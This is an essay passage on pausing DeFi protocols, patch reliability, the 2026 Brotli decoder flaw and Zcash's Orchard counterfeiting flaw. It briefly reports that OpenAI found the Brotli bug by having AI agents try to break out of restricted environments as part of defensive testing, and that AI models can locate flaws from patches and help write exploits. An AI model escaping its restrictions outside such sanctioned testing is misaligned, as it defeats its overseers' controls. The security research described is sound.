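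Key holders' reluctance to act may be as much of a problem as slowness. Elem and Talmon point out in their conference slides that a key holder who acts leaves a signature on a public ledger and may have to answer for a mistake, while one who does nothing can always claim the situation was unclear.

Even a committee willing to pause a contract can't interrupt a single transaction. A blockchain carries out all the steps of a transaction or none of them, so an attacker who fits a theft into one transaction is finished before anyone sees it on the ledger. There may still be warning, because attackers often deploy their attack contract before they use it. Zhou and colleagues found a gap between deployment and attack in 103 incidents, or 56%. For attacks on flaws in a protocol's financial design, the gap averaged about an hour.

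*DeFiFusion* (2026) describes software that detects price manipulation, in which an attacker distorts the price that a contract relies on. The software analyses the contract's code in advance so that it can judge a new transaction within seconds. The paper argues that this leaves time to pause the contract before the network finalises the transaction. Defenders must see the transaction early enough, but an attacker can send it privately to the operators who assemble blocks. Zhou and colleagues found at least 18 incidents where attackers did this.

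A newer approach tests transactions before they take effect. Under Phylax's Credible Layer, which the Linea network adopted in January 2026, a protocol's developers specify conditions that must never occur. The operator that orders Linea's transactions simulates each one and drops any that would cause such a condition. Nobody has to react faster than the thief, but the method covers only the conditions the developers thought of, and customers must trust the operator to apply the checks.

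### How much money do the stops save?

Elem and Talmon have the largest set of figures, but the published versions of their work are inconsistent in places. They start with 705 incidents from 2016 to 2026 and narrow them down as follows.

| Group | Cases | Money involved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All incidents | 705 | $78.81bn |
| Economic collapses that no pause could have prevented, such as FTX | 10 | $61.80bn |
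| Other cases beyond the reach of a stop, such as phishing | 94 | $7.41bn |
| Technical exploits that a stop might have limited | 601 | $9.60bn |
| Those of the 601 in which someone intervened | 130 | $7.51bn |

People intervened in about 22% of the cases where it might have helped. These were mostly the large cases, since they account for 78% of the money. The forum post *Legitimate Overrides* reports 137 interventions. According to the project's website, the Legitimate Intervention Framework, 130 of these were responses to exploits, and the researchers track the other seven separately.

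A more serious discrepancy is in the number of successful interventions, which the website's *Mechanisms of Intervention* puts at 157 of the 601 cases, or 26.1%. That can't be right, because fewer than 157 interventions are on record. The figure probably comes from applying a percentage of money to the number of cases. The project estimates that interventions saved $2.51bn of $9.60bn, or 26.1%, and 26.1% of 601 is 157. A later summary by Elem and Talmon gives the percentage only as a share of money.

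The best available estimate is that stops saved about a quarter of the money they could have saved. This is uncertain because the researchers sometimes describe the $9.60bn as losses and sometimes as money at risk. If it includes only what thieves kept, the $2.51bn saved must be added to it, and the share falls to about 21%. Any figure for money saved also depends on a guess about how much the attacker would otherwise have taken.

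For the 52 cases with the best records, Elem and Talmon compare the results by who acted. These are their revised figures.

| Who acted | Cases | Typical time to contain | Average success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Key holders | 38 | About 30 minutes | 38.0% |
| Committee | 9 | 60 to 90 minutes | 54.4% |
| Vote or wide agreement | 5 | Days to weeks | 87.8% |

The five cases in the last row include the DAO, Sui and Gnosis, where the money was already stuck and the vote decided only whether to return it, so the row doesn't show that votes work best. Elem and Talmon say that it mixes recovery with containment. They regard committees as the "sweet spot", which is plausible, but nine cases are few, and key holders may simply face faster attacks. One of their examples of a committee is Poly Network, where the thief gave $611m back. If the $0.88bn that they credit to committees includes that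 sum, most of it came back because the thief had a change of mind.

In *Efficiency & Success*, the project's website reports that interventions within an hour saved 82.5% of the money at risk on average, those between one and 24 hours saved 38.1%, and later ones saved 10.9%. But the forum post gives 10.9% and 82.5% as the success rates for 2024 and 2025. It is unlikely that both readings are correct, though we would expect acting sooner to save more.

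The claim also fits badly with the table. The key holders' median time was 30 minutes, so at least half of their interventions came within an hour. If those saved 82.5% on average, the key holders' overall average would be above 41% even if every slower intervention saved nothing. Their reported average is 38.0%. The two calculations may use different sets of cases, but until the researchers reconcile them, the one-hour threshold is not a reliable basis for planning.

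Narrow measures did at least as well as broad ones. Freezing particular accounts or functions had an average success of 43.5%, against 40.4% for stopping whole protocols or networks, and was slightly faster at the median. The difference is too small to prove much, but the results suggest that a team loses little protection by building finer controls, provided that they block every route an attacker could use, which Sonic's freeze did not.

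### The price of having a switch

A power to stop a contract has a cost even if nobody ever uses it, because some customers will trust the protocol less. Elem and Talmon add this to the costs of an attack:

expected cost = standing cost + the sum, over every type of attack, of chance × (time to contain × loss per minute + disruption)

Suppose a lending protocol holds $60m and faces one type of attack, which has a 10% chance of happening each year and drains $100,000 a minute. Stopping the protocol causes a one-off disruption that costs $1m. The standing costs below are invented.

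| Who can pause | Time to contain | Expected loss and disruption | Standing cost per year | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Key holders | 30 minutes | $0.4m | $2m | $2.4m |
| Committee | 90 minutes | $1m | $0.5m | $1.5m |
| Vote | 3 days | $6.1m | None | $6.1m |

The committee is the cheapest option, but that depends on the standing cost of trusting the key holders, which nobody can observe. If that cost were $1m instead of $2m, the key holders would be cheapest, at $1.4m.

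Elem and Talmon estimate the standing cost by taking the protocol's market value, applying a discount for the type of power, and adjusting the result for public opinion. To measure opinion, they ran 271 posts from forums and Twitter through software that scores tone from −1 to +1. The average was +0.028, almost exactly neutral. They regard this as support for their prediction that approval lowers the standing cost. However, they had already built that link into their formula, and the scores measure only how people write about interventions. They never tested whether customers leave protocols that have a pause.

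The model also treats disruption as a single shock, however long the pause lasts. That may be reasonable for a stop of a few hours, but a stop of three weeks does more harm to a customer who needs her savings. "Time to contain" has no useful meaning for a theft that takes one transaction. Elem and Talmon present quantities such as the standing cost as aids to thinking, which is the right way to use them.

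### What if the wrong person holds the switch?

The main objection to pause powers is that whoever can stop a contract can abuse that power or lose it to a thief. *Rectifying Administrated ERC20 Tokens* (2021) mentions that an administrator could pause a contract indefinitely and that an outsider could steal the administrator's key. Even a short pause can hurt borrowers, who may lose the assets they pledged if a dishonest key holder blocks repayments while prices are falling. Some emergency measures also look the same as fraud. OpenZeppelin concedes that a team would move customers' money to a backup wallet both in a rescue and in a theft.

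The usual safeguard is to require several signatures to pause a contract. In a discussion on OpenZeppelin's forum, *Should pause actions on a smart contract only require a single signature?*, one side argued that even a few extra seconds can be disastrous, and the other that someone who steals a single key should not be able to halt a protocol. To illustrate the tradeoff, suppose there are five key holders, each with a 60% chance of answering within ten minutes and a 1% chance each year of having their key stolen.

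| Signatures needed | Chance of a pause within ten minutes | Chance per year that thieves hold enough keys |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 of 5 | 99% | 4.9% |
| 2 of 5 | 91% | 0.1% |
| 3 of 5 | 68% | 0.001% |

On these figures, a second signature makes an unauthorised pause about 50 times less likely and slows the response only slightly, while a third slows it a good deal. But the calculation assumes that the keys fail independently, and more signatures don't help much if every signer sees the same false information. Dotcom cites the $1.4bn theft from Bybit, in which attackers altered the screen that the signers relied on, so the signers approved the theft themselves.

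Pausing and restarting can also require different numbers of approvals. One contributor to the forum suggested letting any one member pause the contract but requiring two to resume it, so that a single rogue member could not keep it paused. At Liqwid, another lending protocol, the core team can halt part of the system with one signature, within 5 to 15 minutes, and a separate group can impose a pause with four signatures.

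The second reply is to limit what the power can do. An account that can only pause is much less valuable to a thief than one that can also upgrade the contract or move money. This matters most for automatic systems, which must keep their keys online. For example, the Emergency DAO of Curve, an exchange protocol, can stop the issue of new tokens but can't freeze customers' deposits or withdrawals.

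The Radiant Capital theft of October 2024 shows why these powers need to be separated. Thieves who had compromised developers' devices took $50m. Radiant's council paused the protocol on three blockchains just under two hours after the theft began, and removed the compromised signers that evening.

Another safeguard is a time limit on the pause. In the "safe pause" of *Rectifying Administrated ERC20 Tokens*, any trustee can freeze the contract, but the freeze ends at a deadline and nobody can repeat it for a while. This prevents administrators from freezing customers' money indefinitely. However, an attacker who knows of the flaw can wait for the deadline and strike while the trustees are unable to freeze the contract again.

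The power to pause can also expire, as it had for Balancer's v5 pools. Balancer intended its contracts to eventually be beyond anyone's control, and the power expired before anyone had found the rounding error. Elem and Talmon recommend that the power end only after a security milestone, such as a formal verification or a long period in which rewards are offered for finding flaws and nobody reports a critical one. They also recommend that committees seek regular reappointment. A committee can also give up its power voluntarily, and StakeWise's team started a vote to do so after recovering its $20.7m.

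### Lido's single-use pause

Lido, a service that pools customers' ether and uses it to help run Ethereum, has combined most of these safeguards. Votes of its token holders take days, so it gave a committee a pause mechanism called GateSeal. c4lvin (2026), in *Lido's CircuitBreaker*, explains that the committee can use each GateSeal only once, and that it expires after at most a year even if unused. A rogue committee could therefore pause the service for several days but not indefinitely. In a June 2024 drill, the committee assembled and completed a simulated pause in 25 minutes.

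The design was deliberately inconvenient, to push Lido towards a better one. Every replacement needed a new contract, a security audit and two votes. In 2024 the vote on the new seal ended on 26 April, only five days before the old one expired. Lido's seals have since grown from covering two contracts to more than ten, and there are now four of them. A seal also expires completely even if the committee pauses only some of its contracts, so the committee cannot pause the rest if it discovers the next day that they are in danger too.

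In April 2026, a proposal to Lido's token holders set out a permanent replacement called CircuitBreaker. The committee could still pause each contract only once before asking the token holders for renewed permission, but pausing one contract would not affect its power to pause the others. The committee would also have to regularly send a "heartbeat" transaction to prove that its members were available. If it missed one, it would lose its powers until the token holders appointed a new committee.

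The proposed pause lasts 21 days, up from 11. That allows five days for a vote, five more for a second vote if too few people take part in the first, then at least four for customers to object, and seven for analysis and preparation. A shorter pause might end before the token holders had approved a repair, and the contract would reopen with the flaw still in it. The token holders could change the length, but only to between 5 and 60 days, so that someone who gained control of a vote could not close the service for years. These rules limit abuse of the pause reasonably well, but a pause could still keep customers from their money for three weeks.

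### Contracts that nobody can stop

Some developers and users reject all of these arrangements. To them, a contract deserves trust because nobody can make exceptions to it. Anyone who can freeze a thief's account can freeze other accounts too, and a government, a court or a criminal can force the key holders to do so. In January 2026 Tether, which issues a token worth one dollar, froze $182m in wallets linked to Venezuela's state oil company. The issuer of a token that nobody can freeze could not have done this or come under pressure to do it. The people who kept the old Ethereum ledger going in 2016 said their aim was to "keep censorship-resistant ethereum going". In their view, returning the DAO's money broke a promise to everyone who had relied on the rules.

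There is also a security argument for contracts that no one can stop or change, since they have no key for a thief to steal. Liquity, a lending protocol, launched contracts that its own team cannot disable or change. Dotcom reports that this appealed to users who want as few points of attack as possible.

An unstoppable contract becomes a problem when its code turns out to be wrong. OpenZeppelin points out that attackers continue to exploit contracts that have passed an audit, in reply to developers who say they can handle any threat they can anticipate in the contract itself. Euler, a lending protocol with no immediate way to stop, lost $197m in March 2023 and got money back only by negotiating with the thief. Customers of an unstoppable contract rely on its code being sound from the first day, which is more likely for a small contract with fixed rules than for a protocol that keeps adding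 features.

A contract can stop some operations automatically without giving anyone the power to stop it, as Liquity's newer token, BOLD, does. If the outside price reports for an asset that borrowers pledge become out of date, the contract blocks new borrowing against that asset but still lets borrowers reduce their debts. No one decides when this happens, so there is no key to steal or abuse. A developer at Lido has suggested a more general version, in which anyone could trigger a pause by submitting proof that a transaction breaks one of the protocol's guarantees. Lido would first have to state all of those guarantees precisely enough for a program to check.

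## When does a patch to code close the flaw?

A pause gives engineers time to repair a system, and the repair is usually a patch. A patch closes the flaw only if it removes the cause, adds no new fault, and reaches the people who run the flawed code before an attacker does.

### Blocking one route and leaving the cause

Engineers often write a patch for the particular attack they have seen. Suppose a server crashes when someone types a name longer than 255 letters into a form, and the patch makes the form reject long names. If the fault is in the code that stores names, an attacker can still trigger it by uploading a customer list that contains a long name. The second attack uses a variant, which is a flaw with the same cause as a known one.

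Some zero-days, the flaws that attackers exploit before a patch exists, are variants of flaws that were already known. *Déjà vu-lnerability* (2021), by Maddie Stone of Project Zero, Google's team for finding flaws in widely used software, found that 6 of the 24 zero-days detected in 2020 were closely related to flaws that were already public. For some of them, attackers had to change only a line or two of an old exploit. Stone's later review for Google, *The Ups and Downs of 0-days* (2023), classed 17 of the 41 zero-days of 2022 as variants of previously reported flaws.

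These counts are several years old and include only the attacks that defenders caught. Defenders probably watch most closely around flaws they already know, so they may catch variants more often than other zero-days. Still, in each of those 17 cases, a report of a related flaw had given somebody a reason to look for the variant.

A smart-contract wallet made by the company Parity failed twice in 2017 for much the same reason. Many customers' wallets relied on one shared contract for their code, which included a set-up function that made whoever called it the owner. In July, attackers called the function again on wallets that were already in use and took them over. Parity's patch let the function run only once per contract, but the first caller still became the owner, and nobody had run it on the shared contract itself. In November someone did, became that contract's owner and destroyed it,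 which left the wallets with no code to move their money. *The Dark Side of Upgrades* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2025) puts the losses at about $34m in July and $155m in November.

### Adding a new fault

Any change to a program can break something that worked, as Beattie and colleagues found with vendors' patches. The consequences can be worse in a smart contract, because it may hold a great deal of money by the time its developers upgrade it.

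Wang and colleagues made the first large survey of such upgrades. They searched the histories of Ethereum and BNB Chain for contracts that had run code from more than one other contract. They kept those that store the address of that code where it can change, and recorded each change. They found 83,085 upgraded contracts, about a tenth of all contracts that can be upgraded. Many of these share the same code, so there are only 20,902 distinct upgrade histories. They also collected 37 security incidents involving upgradeable contracts from four public databases.

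| What went wrong | Incidents | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Someone deliberately installed malicious code | 14 | Radiant Capital, 2024 |
| The new code contained a mistake in its logic | 12 | SafeMoon, 2023 |
| Old and new code, or the proxy and its code, were incompatible | 7 | EFVault, 2023 |
| Developers did not set up the contract properly | 4 | Ronin, 2024 |

The 14 malicious upgrades were thefts or frauds, mostly by people with stolen keys, so they don't show how often an honest repair goes wrong. The other 23 are more useful here, though some added features instead of fixing flaws, and at least one may have been deliberately harmful.

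Some of the mistakes were tiny. SafeMoon added a function that was meant to let only approved accounts create tokens. A stray exclamation mark, which means "not" in the contract's programming language, reversed the check, so everyone except the approved accounts could create tokens. The loss was about $8m.

Other faults are hard to see in the new code alone. EFVault's first version stored the maximum deposit, a very large number, in one storage location. The second version used the same location for a multiplier in its valuations but never replaced the old number, so the contract calculated enormous profits for customers. At XBridge, one upgrade allowed the registered owner of a token to withdraw tokens without having deposited any, and a later one allowed anybody to register as an owner. Together the two changes made theft possible, which a reviewer who read only the second might have missed.

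An upgrade can also do harm without an attacker. In May 2023 a change to the lending protocol Aave removed a function that other contracts relied on, which left about $110m stuck for a week. Wang and colleagues count this sum and the $155m locked at Parity in their total of more than $400m. The two make up more than half of that total, so it does not measure only stolen money.

Their list also omits the 2022 attack on the Nomad bridge, which moved tokens between blockchains. The bridge lost $190m, more than any incident on the list. Rezaei, Eshghie and colleagues (2025), in *SoK: Root Causes of $1 Billion Loss in Smart Contract Real-World Attacks*, trace the loss to one mistake during an upgrade. Someone ran a set-up function with the wrong value, and the bridge then accepted every message as valid, including false requests to pay out. The code could have passed a careful review, because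 the error was in how someone installed it.

Dividing the 23 apparently accidental incidents by the 20,902 upgrade histories gives a rough estimate of how often upgrades go wrong, about one in 900. It is only rough because the two counts cover different blockchains and the databases miss some incidents. Of the 31,407 "issues" that Wang and colleagues report across their collection, 19,619 are contracts that leave the standard place for an administrator's address empty, which suggests untidy permissions more than a flaw that a thief could use. I would worry more about the 1,867 upgrades that returned a contract to code it had used before, since these can bring back a flaw that an earlier upgrade removed.

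### Showing attackers where to look

A patch can also help attackers find the flaw it fixes. If the source code is public, they can read which lines changed. If it isn't, they can use software to compare the old and new versions of the finished program and pick out the few functions that differ. If one of these now rejects any message longer than eight bytes, an attacker can infer that the old version accepted longer messages, send it one of nine bytes, and see what breaks. Anthropic's test on Windows flaws showed that AI models can now do this within hours.

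Defenders can't stop attackers from comparing the old code with the patched code, so they try to shorten the time between when attackers can see a fix and when users install it. They usually begin by keeping the flaw private. Under its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), OpenAI first reports flaws it finds in other people's software privately and avoids public bug trackers. It usually publishes only after the maintainers agree, but reserves the right to inform others without their consent.

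The maintainers can then write the repair in private and release it everywhere at once. Node.js, widely used software for running JavaScript programs on servers, appears to work this way. It lists the security fixes in version 26.3.1 under a project named "nodejs-private", which suggests that its engineers prepared them outside the public code. Its *july 2026 security releases* (2026) also told users in advance that fixes for three supported versions would arrive on or shortly after 28 July, and that the worst flaw was of high severity, so administrators could arrange for staff to be ready. Releasing the three fixes together matters because a fix for one version would show attackers how to attack the other two.

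Some networks can switch off the flawed part before anyone sees the repair, as Zcash did in 2026. Other operators have to accept some exposure. Holding back a finished fix leaves users vulnerable until the announced date, and some users never get a fix. Node.js warns that the flaws fixed in every security release also affect old versions it no longer supports, so attackers can learn from each release about a flaw that will stay open on machines running those versions.

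Maintainers could instead publish a fix quietly and describe it as routine. This gives attackers less information about the flaw, but it also gives users no reason to install the fix quickly. In 2026 the maintainers of a Google project did this by accident.

### Reaching the people who need it

Brotli is a free Google program that compresses data so that web pages load faster, and developers build it into many other programs. When its decoder, the part that unpacks the data, received one kind of malformed input, it requested more data instead of stopping with an error. It kept adding the incoming bytes to a space that holds only eight, and the extra bytes overwrote neighbouring memory. An attacker who supplied the right bytes could crash the program, read some of its memory or possibly take control of it.

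Evgenii Kliuchnikov, a Google engineer, fixed the flaw in Brotli's public source code on 27 February 2026. According to iTnews' *Node2Shell flaw embedded in apps and dev tools far beyond Node.js*, he described the change as one to "detect and report invalid stream earlier" and did not mention security. Google did not release a new version. Brotli releases were rare. Version 1.1 came out in August 2023 and version 1.2 in October 2025, according to Tux Machines' *Google's Brotli 1.2 Released After Two Years with Faster Compression* (2025). Other projects generally build on released versions, so they kept shipping the faulty decoder for nearly eight months.

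OpenAI found the flaw while testing its own defences by having AI agents try to break out of restricted environments. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports OpenAI's explanation that the February correction came before anyone knew the bug was a security vulnerability. The response was quick once OpenAI reported the bug as a vulnerability.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
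| --- | --- |
| 27 February | Correction appears in Brotli's public source code |
| 21 October | Google releases three corrected versions of Brotli, and Node.js releases its own fix |
| 22 October | Someone publishes a demonstration of an attack |
| 23 October | Corrected Python packages become available |
| 25 October | Microsoft releases emergency updates for its .NET software |
| 26 October | The security firm ELLIO reports attack traffic |
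| 27 October | CISA adds the flaw to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities |

TechRadar's *Microsoft and others scramble to patch 'HTTP2Shell' flaw* (2026) cites a website tracking the flaw, which reported that the first demonstration caused only a crash and a limited memory leak on standard versions. Whoever wrote it may have compared the old and new code, but Node.js had also published a clear description of the error the day before. Within a week, Help Net Security's *Brotli bug reaches far beyond Node.js (CVE-2026-111497)* (2026) reported that the security company Imperva had taken control of a standard Node.js program after several attempts, and that ELLIO had seen a public exploit in use.

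The harm so far is hard to judge. Clubic's *Node2Shell* notes that CISA named no attackers or victims when it confirmed the attacks. Google rated the flaw 9.2 out of 10, while Microsoft and Red Hat, which supplies a version of the Linux operating system, each rated it 8.1. Red Hat said it had seen no reliable public exploit that takes control of a machine. A program is at risk only if it unpacks Brotli data from a source that an attacker controls or can impersonate.

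Even after 21 October, the corrected code still had to reach the many products that contain their own copies of the decoder, including Node.js, .NET and desktop programs such as Signal and Slack. Updating the operating system's copy does not change the others. Each supplier has to issue an update, and each user has to install it and restart the program. Some companies also have to rebuild their own applications that contain the old code. When iTnews' *Fixes for Google Brotli flaw arrive for Microsoft .NET, PHP and Linux* appeared, several Linux suppliers had shipped corrected packages, but Red Hat had none for its main product.

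Red Hat advised customers in the meantime to reject Brotli data from people they do not trust. ITmedia's *OSを更新しても防げない 「Brotli」に重大脆弱性、Node.jsに潜む“見えない侵入口* (2026), a Japanese report, explains that this protects a server from malicious requests, but not from malicious replies when it fetches data from elsewhere. The standard Node.js function for fetching data has no setting that avoids the problem, so its users need the patch. Installing the patch will not remove an intruder who has already got in.

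The February correction seems to have been sound, since the October releases included it, but nobody had recognised that this ordinary bug fix closed a security hole. IBTimes UK's *Google's Brotli Bug Could Let Hackers Hijack Apps* (2026) reports that OpenAI's security tools identified the change as significant. Maintainers could use such tools to search their past corrections for other unrecognised security fixes. Attackers can run the same search and need to find only one fix that hasn't been released.

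### Why a patch is still usually the right first repair

Many flaws are confined to a small part of the code. The Brotli decoder, for example, mishandled one kind of bad input, and an engineer could correct that without changing how Brotli compresses data. Replacing the whole library would have taken much longer and required changes to every product that contains it.

A small change is also less likely to introduce a new mistake, and it is easier to check. Suppose programmers leave one serious mistake in every 5,000 lines of new code. A rewrite of 20,000 lines would contain about four, while a ten-line patch would have a 0.2% chance of containing one. Patched lines may be riskier than average, because engineers write them in a hurry and often in code that somebody else designed. But even at ten times the risk, the chance is only about 2%, and a reviewer can read ten lines several times. These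 figures are invented, but even if they were far off, the rewrite would still be likely to contain more serious mistakes than the patch.

The upgrade failures support the same conclusion. Wang and colleagues warn that complex changes to how a contract stores its data are especially risky. A redesign that keeps its customers' balances has to make this kind of change. XBridge's upgrades replaced old ledgers with new ones, and EFVault's error arose because its second version took over data from the first.

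The argument is weaker for smart contracts than for most software. Rezaei and colleagues studied 50 of the costliest contract attacks between 2022 and early 2025, which took $1.09bn in total, and assigned each a root cause. Ordinary coding weaknesses accounted for 28%, flawed economic design or logic for 24%, failures in running and governing the protocol for another 24%, and outside dependencies for the rest. The researchers picked the attacks by size, so coding weaknesses may be more common among smaller ones. But the large ones often had no faulty line of code to correct, and an AI model's weights have no such line either.

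### Signs that the flaw is in the design

Repeated variants are the most visible sign that a patch has not closed a flaw. If a close relative of a patched flaw turns up, engineers may have blocked one way to exploit it without fixing the cause. Internet Explorer's script engine had four related flaws between 2018 and 2020. Attackers exploited all four, and each arose because the browser lost track of values still in use. By the third, it was reasonable to ask why the engine allowed this mistake at all. Variants do not prove that the cause remains, however, because a published flaw attracts researchers to the same part of a program, where closer scrutiny may turn up several unrelated mistakes.

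Another sign is a repair that works only if every programmer remembers it. Google wrote the Brotli decoder in C, which leaves programmers to make sure that data fits the space set aside for it. Go, the language used for some other versions of Brotli, checks this automatically. IBTimes UK reports that the same malformed data can still crash those versions but cannot overwrite their memory. One smart-contract standard similarly guards against storage clashes by having a proxy keep its administrator's address in a reserved location that other data is very unlikely to occupy, so developers no longer have to choose a safe place each time.

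Design flaws are hardest to patch when they involve a rule that no single component enforces. Euler, the lending protocol that lost $197m in 2023, depended on every borrower holding enough assets to cover their debts. Its borrowing and withdrawal functions checked this, but one minor function did not. Rezaei and colleagues describe how the attacker combined that function with a discount for buying up failing loans and a very large loan that lasted for a single transaction. They think the developers' intention was wrong and the code carried it out correctly.

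Adding the missing check would have been a small patch and would have stopped this attack, but the next function that someone added would have needed its own check. If the contract instead tests every borrower's position at the end of each transaction, whatever functions it used, developers don't have to remember to add a check to each one. The café's gift card patch has the same weakness as the single check, because there is still no till that keeps the total that customers have paid in and spent.

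## How did Zcash stop, patch and then replace a flawed system in 2026?

Zcash is a cryptocurrency, launched in 2016, that lets people pay each other without revealing who paid whom or how much. In May 2026 a researcher found that part of it would accept false payments, so a thief could have created coins from nothing without anyone noticing. Zcash's developers disabled that part, corrected it, and opened a replacement at the end of July. They built the replacement mainly because correcting the flaw could not show whether anyone had already exploited it.

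### Hidden payments and public totals

Some of Zcash's coins, known as ZEC, are in public accounts, where anyone can see every payment. The rest are in shielded pools, which are groups of coins whose transfers hide the amount and the people involved. In May 2026 the newest pool was Orchard, which had opened four years earlier. Two older pools, Sprout and Sapling, still held some coins.

The computers that run the network use zero-knowledge proofs to check hidden payments. A zero-knowledge proof is data that shows a statement is true without revealing anything else. When Alice pays Bob 5 ZEC inside Orchard, her wallet attaches a proof that she owns enough coins in the pool, that she has not spent them before, and that the payment creates no new ones. The other computers check the proof without learning the amount. The proof is their only check on the payment, so if they accept a false one,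 counterfeit coins can enter the pool.

Amounts become public when coins enter or leave a pool, so the network can keep a running balance for each pool and reject any withdrawal larger than that balance. Zcash's developers call this rule the turnstile. The same rule was in force years ago when users moved from Sprout to Sapling, according to *What is the turnstile in Zcash?*, a help page from the Zcash Open Development Lab (ZODL), one of several groups that build the software.

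### The missing constraint

To make a proof, a wallet in effect fills in a very long worksheet, called a circuit. Equations called constraints link the numbers on the worksheet, and the proof shows only that the numbers satisfy those constraints. If the designers leave out a constraint, a worksheet with false numbers can pass.

Orchard's circuit lacked a constraint in the part that multiplies a value, called the base, by another number. For a simplified example in ordinary arithmetic, suppose the base is 10 and the multiplier is 7, so the right answer is 70. The circuit splits the 7 into 3 and 4, calculates 3 × 10 and 4 × 10, and adds the results. The second calculation took many steps, and the constraints kept the base the same from step to step but did not ensure that it was the true base. A dishonest wallet could use 3 instead of 10 in the second calculation, get 30 + 12 = 42, and prove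 that 7 × 10 is 42. It could prove other wrong answers by substituting other numbers.

Orchard multiplies points on a curve instead of ordinary numbers, but it had the same kind of gap. *Orchard Vulnerability Successfully Remediated*, ZODL's account of the incident, says an attacker could have used the gap to spend the same Orchard coins more than once. Each extra spend would have had the same effect as forging coins.

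The flaw had existed since Orchard opened in May 2022. *The Orchard Counterfeiting Vulnerability* (Wilcox, McGee and Hornby, 2026) describes how Shielded Labs, a nonprofit that funds Zcash development, hired Taylor Hornby in April 2026 to look for flaws before attackers found them. On 28 May Anthropic released a new AI model, Opus 4.8. Hornby used it to examine the Orchard circuit and found the missing constraint the next day. With the model's help, he then wrote a complete exploit and ran it on a private test network, where it produced unlimited, undetectable counterfeit ZEC. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists the flaw with a severity of 9.3 out of 10.

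### Why the developers disabled Orchard first

Hornby reported the flaw to ZODL just before midnight on 29 May. ZODL's engineers confirmed it within hours and had chosen a remedy by the end of the next day. They could not impose a fix themselves, because Zcash's rules depend on the software that independent miners (who assemble payments into blocks), exchanges and other operators choose to run. They also had to decide what those operators, and anyone watching them, would learn from the new software.

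Publishing the corrected circuit would have revealed exactly which constraint had been missing, so ZODL split the repair into two rule changes. The first only banned Orchard transactions, so anyone reading the code could learn where the flaw was but not what it was. The second contained the correction, and ZODL withheld its source code until the ban was in force and an attacker who worked out the flaw could no longer use the pool. The same plan worked best for the payments company in the earlier example, which kept running quietly while it prepared the fix and stopped when it published it.

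The two changes also needed different kinds of upgrade. A soft fork adds a restriction, so computers running the old software still accept blocks that obey the new rules. Banning Orchard transactions is a restriction, so a soft fork was enough. The correction changed which proofs count as valid, and the old software would have rejected the new proofs, so it needed a hard fork, the kind of change Ethereum made after the DAO theft.

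The Zcash project (2026) disclosed little about the Orchard ban in the release notes for zcashd, the older of Zcash's two main programs for running the network. It listed seven security problems, described the first six in some detail, and put the ban last as a "precautionary" measure.

| Time (US Eastern) | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 29 May, 11.53 p.m. | Hornby reports the flaw to ZODL |
| 31 May, evening | ZODL begins to warn miners and exchanges in private |
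| 1 June, about 7.30 p.m. | Miners and exchanges have the software for the ban |
| 1 June, 10 p.m. | Planned start of the ban, which fails |
| 2 June, about midnight | A second version of the software disables Orchard |
| 2 June, about 3 a.m. | The network is stable again |
| 3 June, 12.05 a.m. | Orchard reopens with the corrected circuit |
| 4 June | Wilcox, McGee and Hornby disclose that the flaw allowed undetectable forgery |
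| 28 July | Ironwood, the replacement pool, opens |

The plan had a weak point on the evening of 1 June, when for roughly four and a half hours people outside the small group of engineers had software that singled out Orchard while Orchard was still open. An attacker among them would still have had to find the missing constraint within those hours. Hornby found it in about a day with the new model, but he had prepared for weeks and had his own tools for directing the model. The risk was probably small, but it would have been larger if ZODL had sent out the correction itself.

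### The failed first attempt and the split

ZODL blames the failure at 10 p.m. on "coordination challenges" and doesn't explain further. The miners had received the software only a couple of hours earlier. The rush shows in the zcashd notes, which give one starting block for the ban near the top and another, 60 blocks earlier, further down. The earlier block is probably left over from the first attempt. The Zcash Foundation, which maintains Zebra, the other main program, also needed two releases to impose the ban.

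Some miners had not upgraded when the ban began. They could still add Orchard payments to their blocks, but the upgraded majority rejected those blocks and everything built on them. The zcashd notes had warned miners of this. For a while there were several competing versions of the ledger. In a comment under *Coordinated Zcash Network Upgrade Underway* (2026), the public notice of the suspension, the operator of a website that tracks the blockchain reported that the longest losing branch had 25 blocks and that the network discarded 37 blocks in total.

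At Zcash's normal rate of one block every 75 seconds, 25 blocks take about half an hour to mine. The miners who produced the discarded blocks lost their rewards. A shop that had accepted a payment on a losing branch might have seen it disappear, although most such payments could go into a later block. Nobody has published a figure for money lost this way.

Orchard reopened ten hours later than the public notice had scheduled, which was 2 p.m. on 2 June. Even then, many people could not use their coins. Wallet makers usually get long notice of a hard fork, but this time they got almost none. In the replies to ZODL's account, a user of one wallet complained that they could not send anything, and others reported that well-known tracking websites were still showing the old branch. One of them feared that Foundry, a mining company with perhaps 30% of Zcash's mining power, had not upgraded, because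 its website had not. An outdated website is poor evidence of what a company's mining machines are running, but ordinary users had little other information. ZODL describes the suspension as lasting about 24 hours, which is right for the network, though some customers waited longer.

These drawbacks seem modest compared with the risk of leaving the flaw in place. Orchard held roughly 4 million ZEC, about a quarter of all coins, and an attacker who learned of the flaw could have created an unlimited number more.

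### Why the patch could not settle the past

The correction could not show whether anyone had exploited the flaw in the previous four years. On a public ledger, investigators could have searched old payments for counterfeit coins. Orchard's records hide the amounts, and a false proof that used this flaw looks like a true one. Rechecking the old proofs under the corrected rules would not help either, because honest wallets had made their proofs for the old circuit and those would also fail.

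ZODL announced that it had found no evidence of exploitation and that the total supply "remains safe". The first statement is true but provides little assurance, because forgery inside Orchard would have left no evidence. The public balances show only that total withdrawals from Orchard had not exceeded total deposits.

Wilcox and colleagues wrote more frankly that cryptography alone cannot show whether anyone had forged coins. They gave three reasons for thinking it unlikely: skilled cryptographers had studied Orchard for years without seeing the flaw, Hornby is unusually good at this work and had the newest tools, and the network closed the hole within days of his report. The first reason is the strongest, because a thief would have had to find a flaw that many experts had missed. The speed of the repair matters less, because it limits only what an attacker could have done after 29 May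 2026, not in the four years before. The three also have a stake in the answer, since Zooko Wilcox founded Zcash and the other two work for or with Shielded Labs.

The price of ZEC fell and then rebounded by 42%, according to The Block's *ZEC rebounds 42% as ZODL founder details two-step emergency upgrade*. Arthur Hayes, a founder of the exchange BitMEX, sold all his ZEC. He thought exploitation "extremely unlikely" but wanted "perfection, not improbability" from a private currency, according to Asianet Newsable's *Zcash's Ironwood Upgrade Activates Tomorrow After 60-Day 'Wartime Mode' Sprint*.

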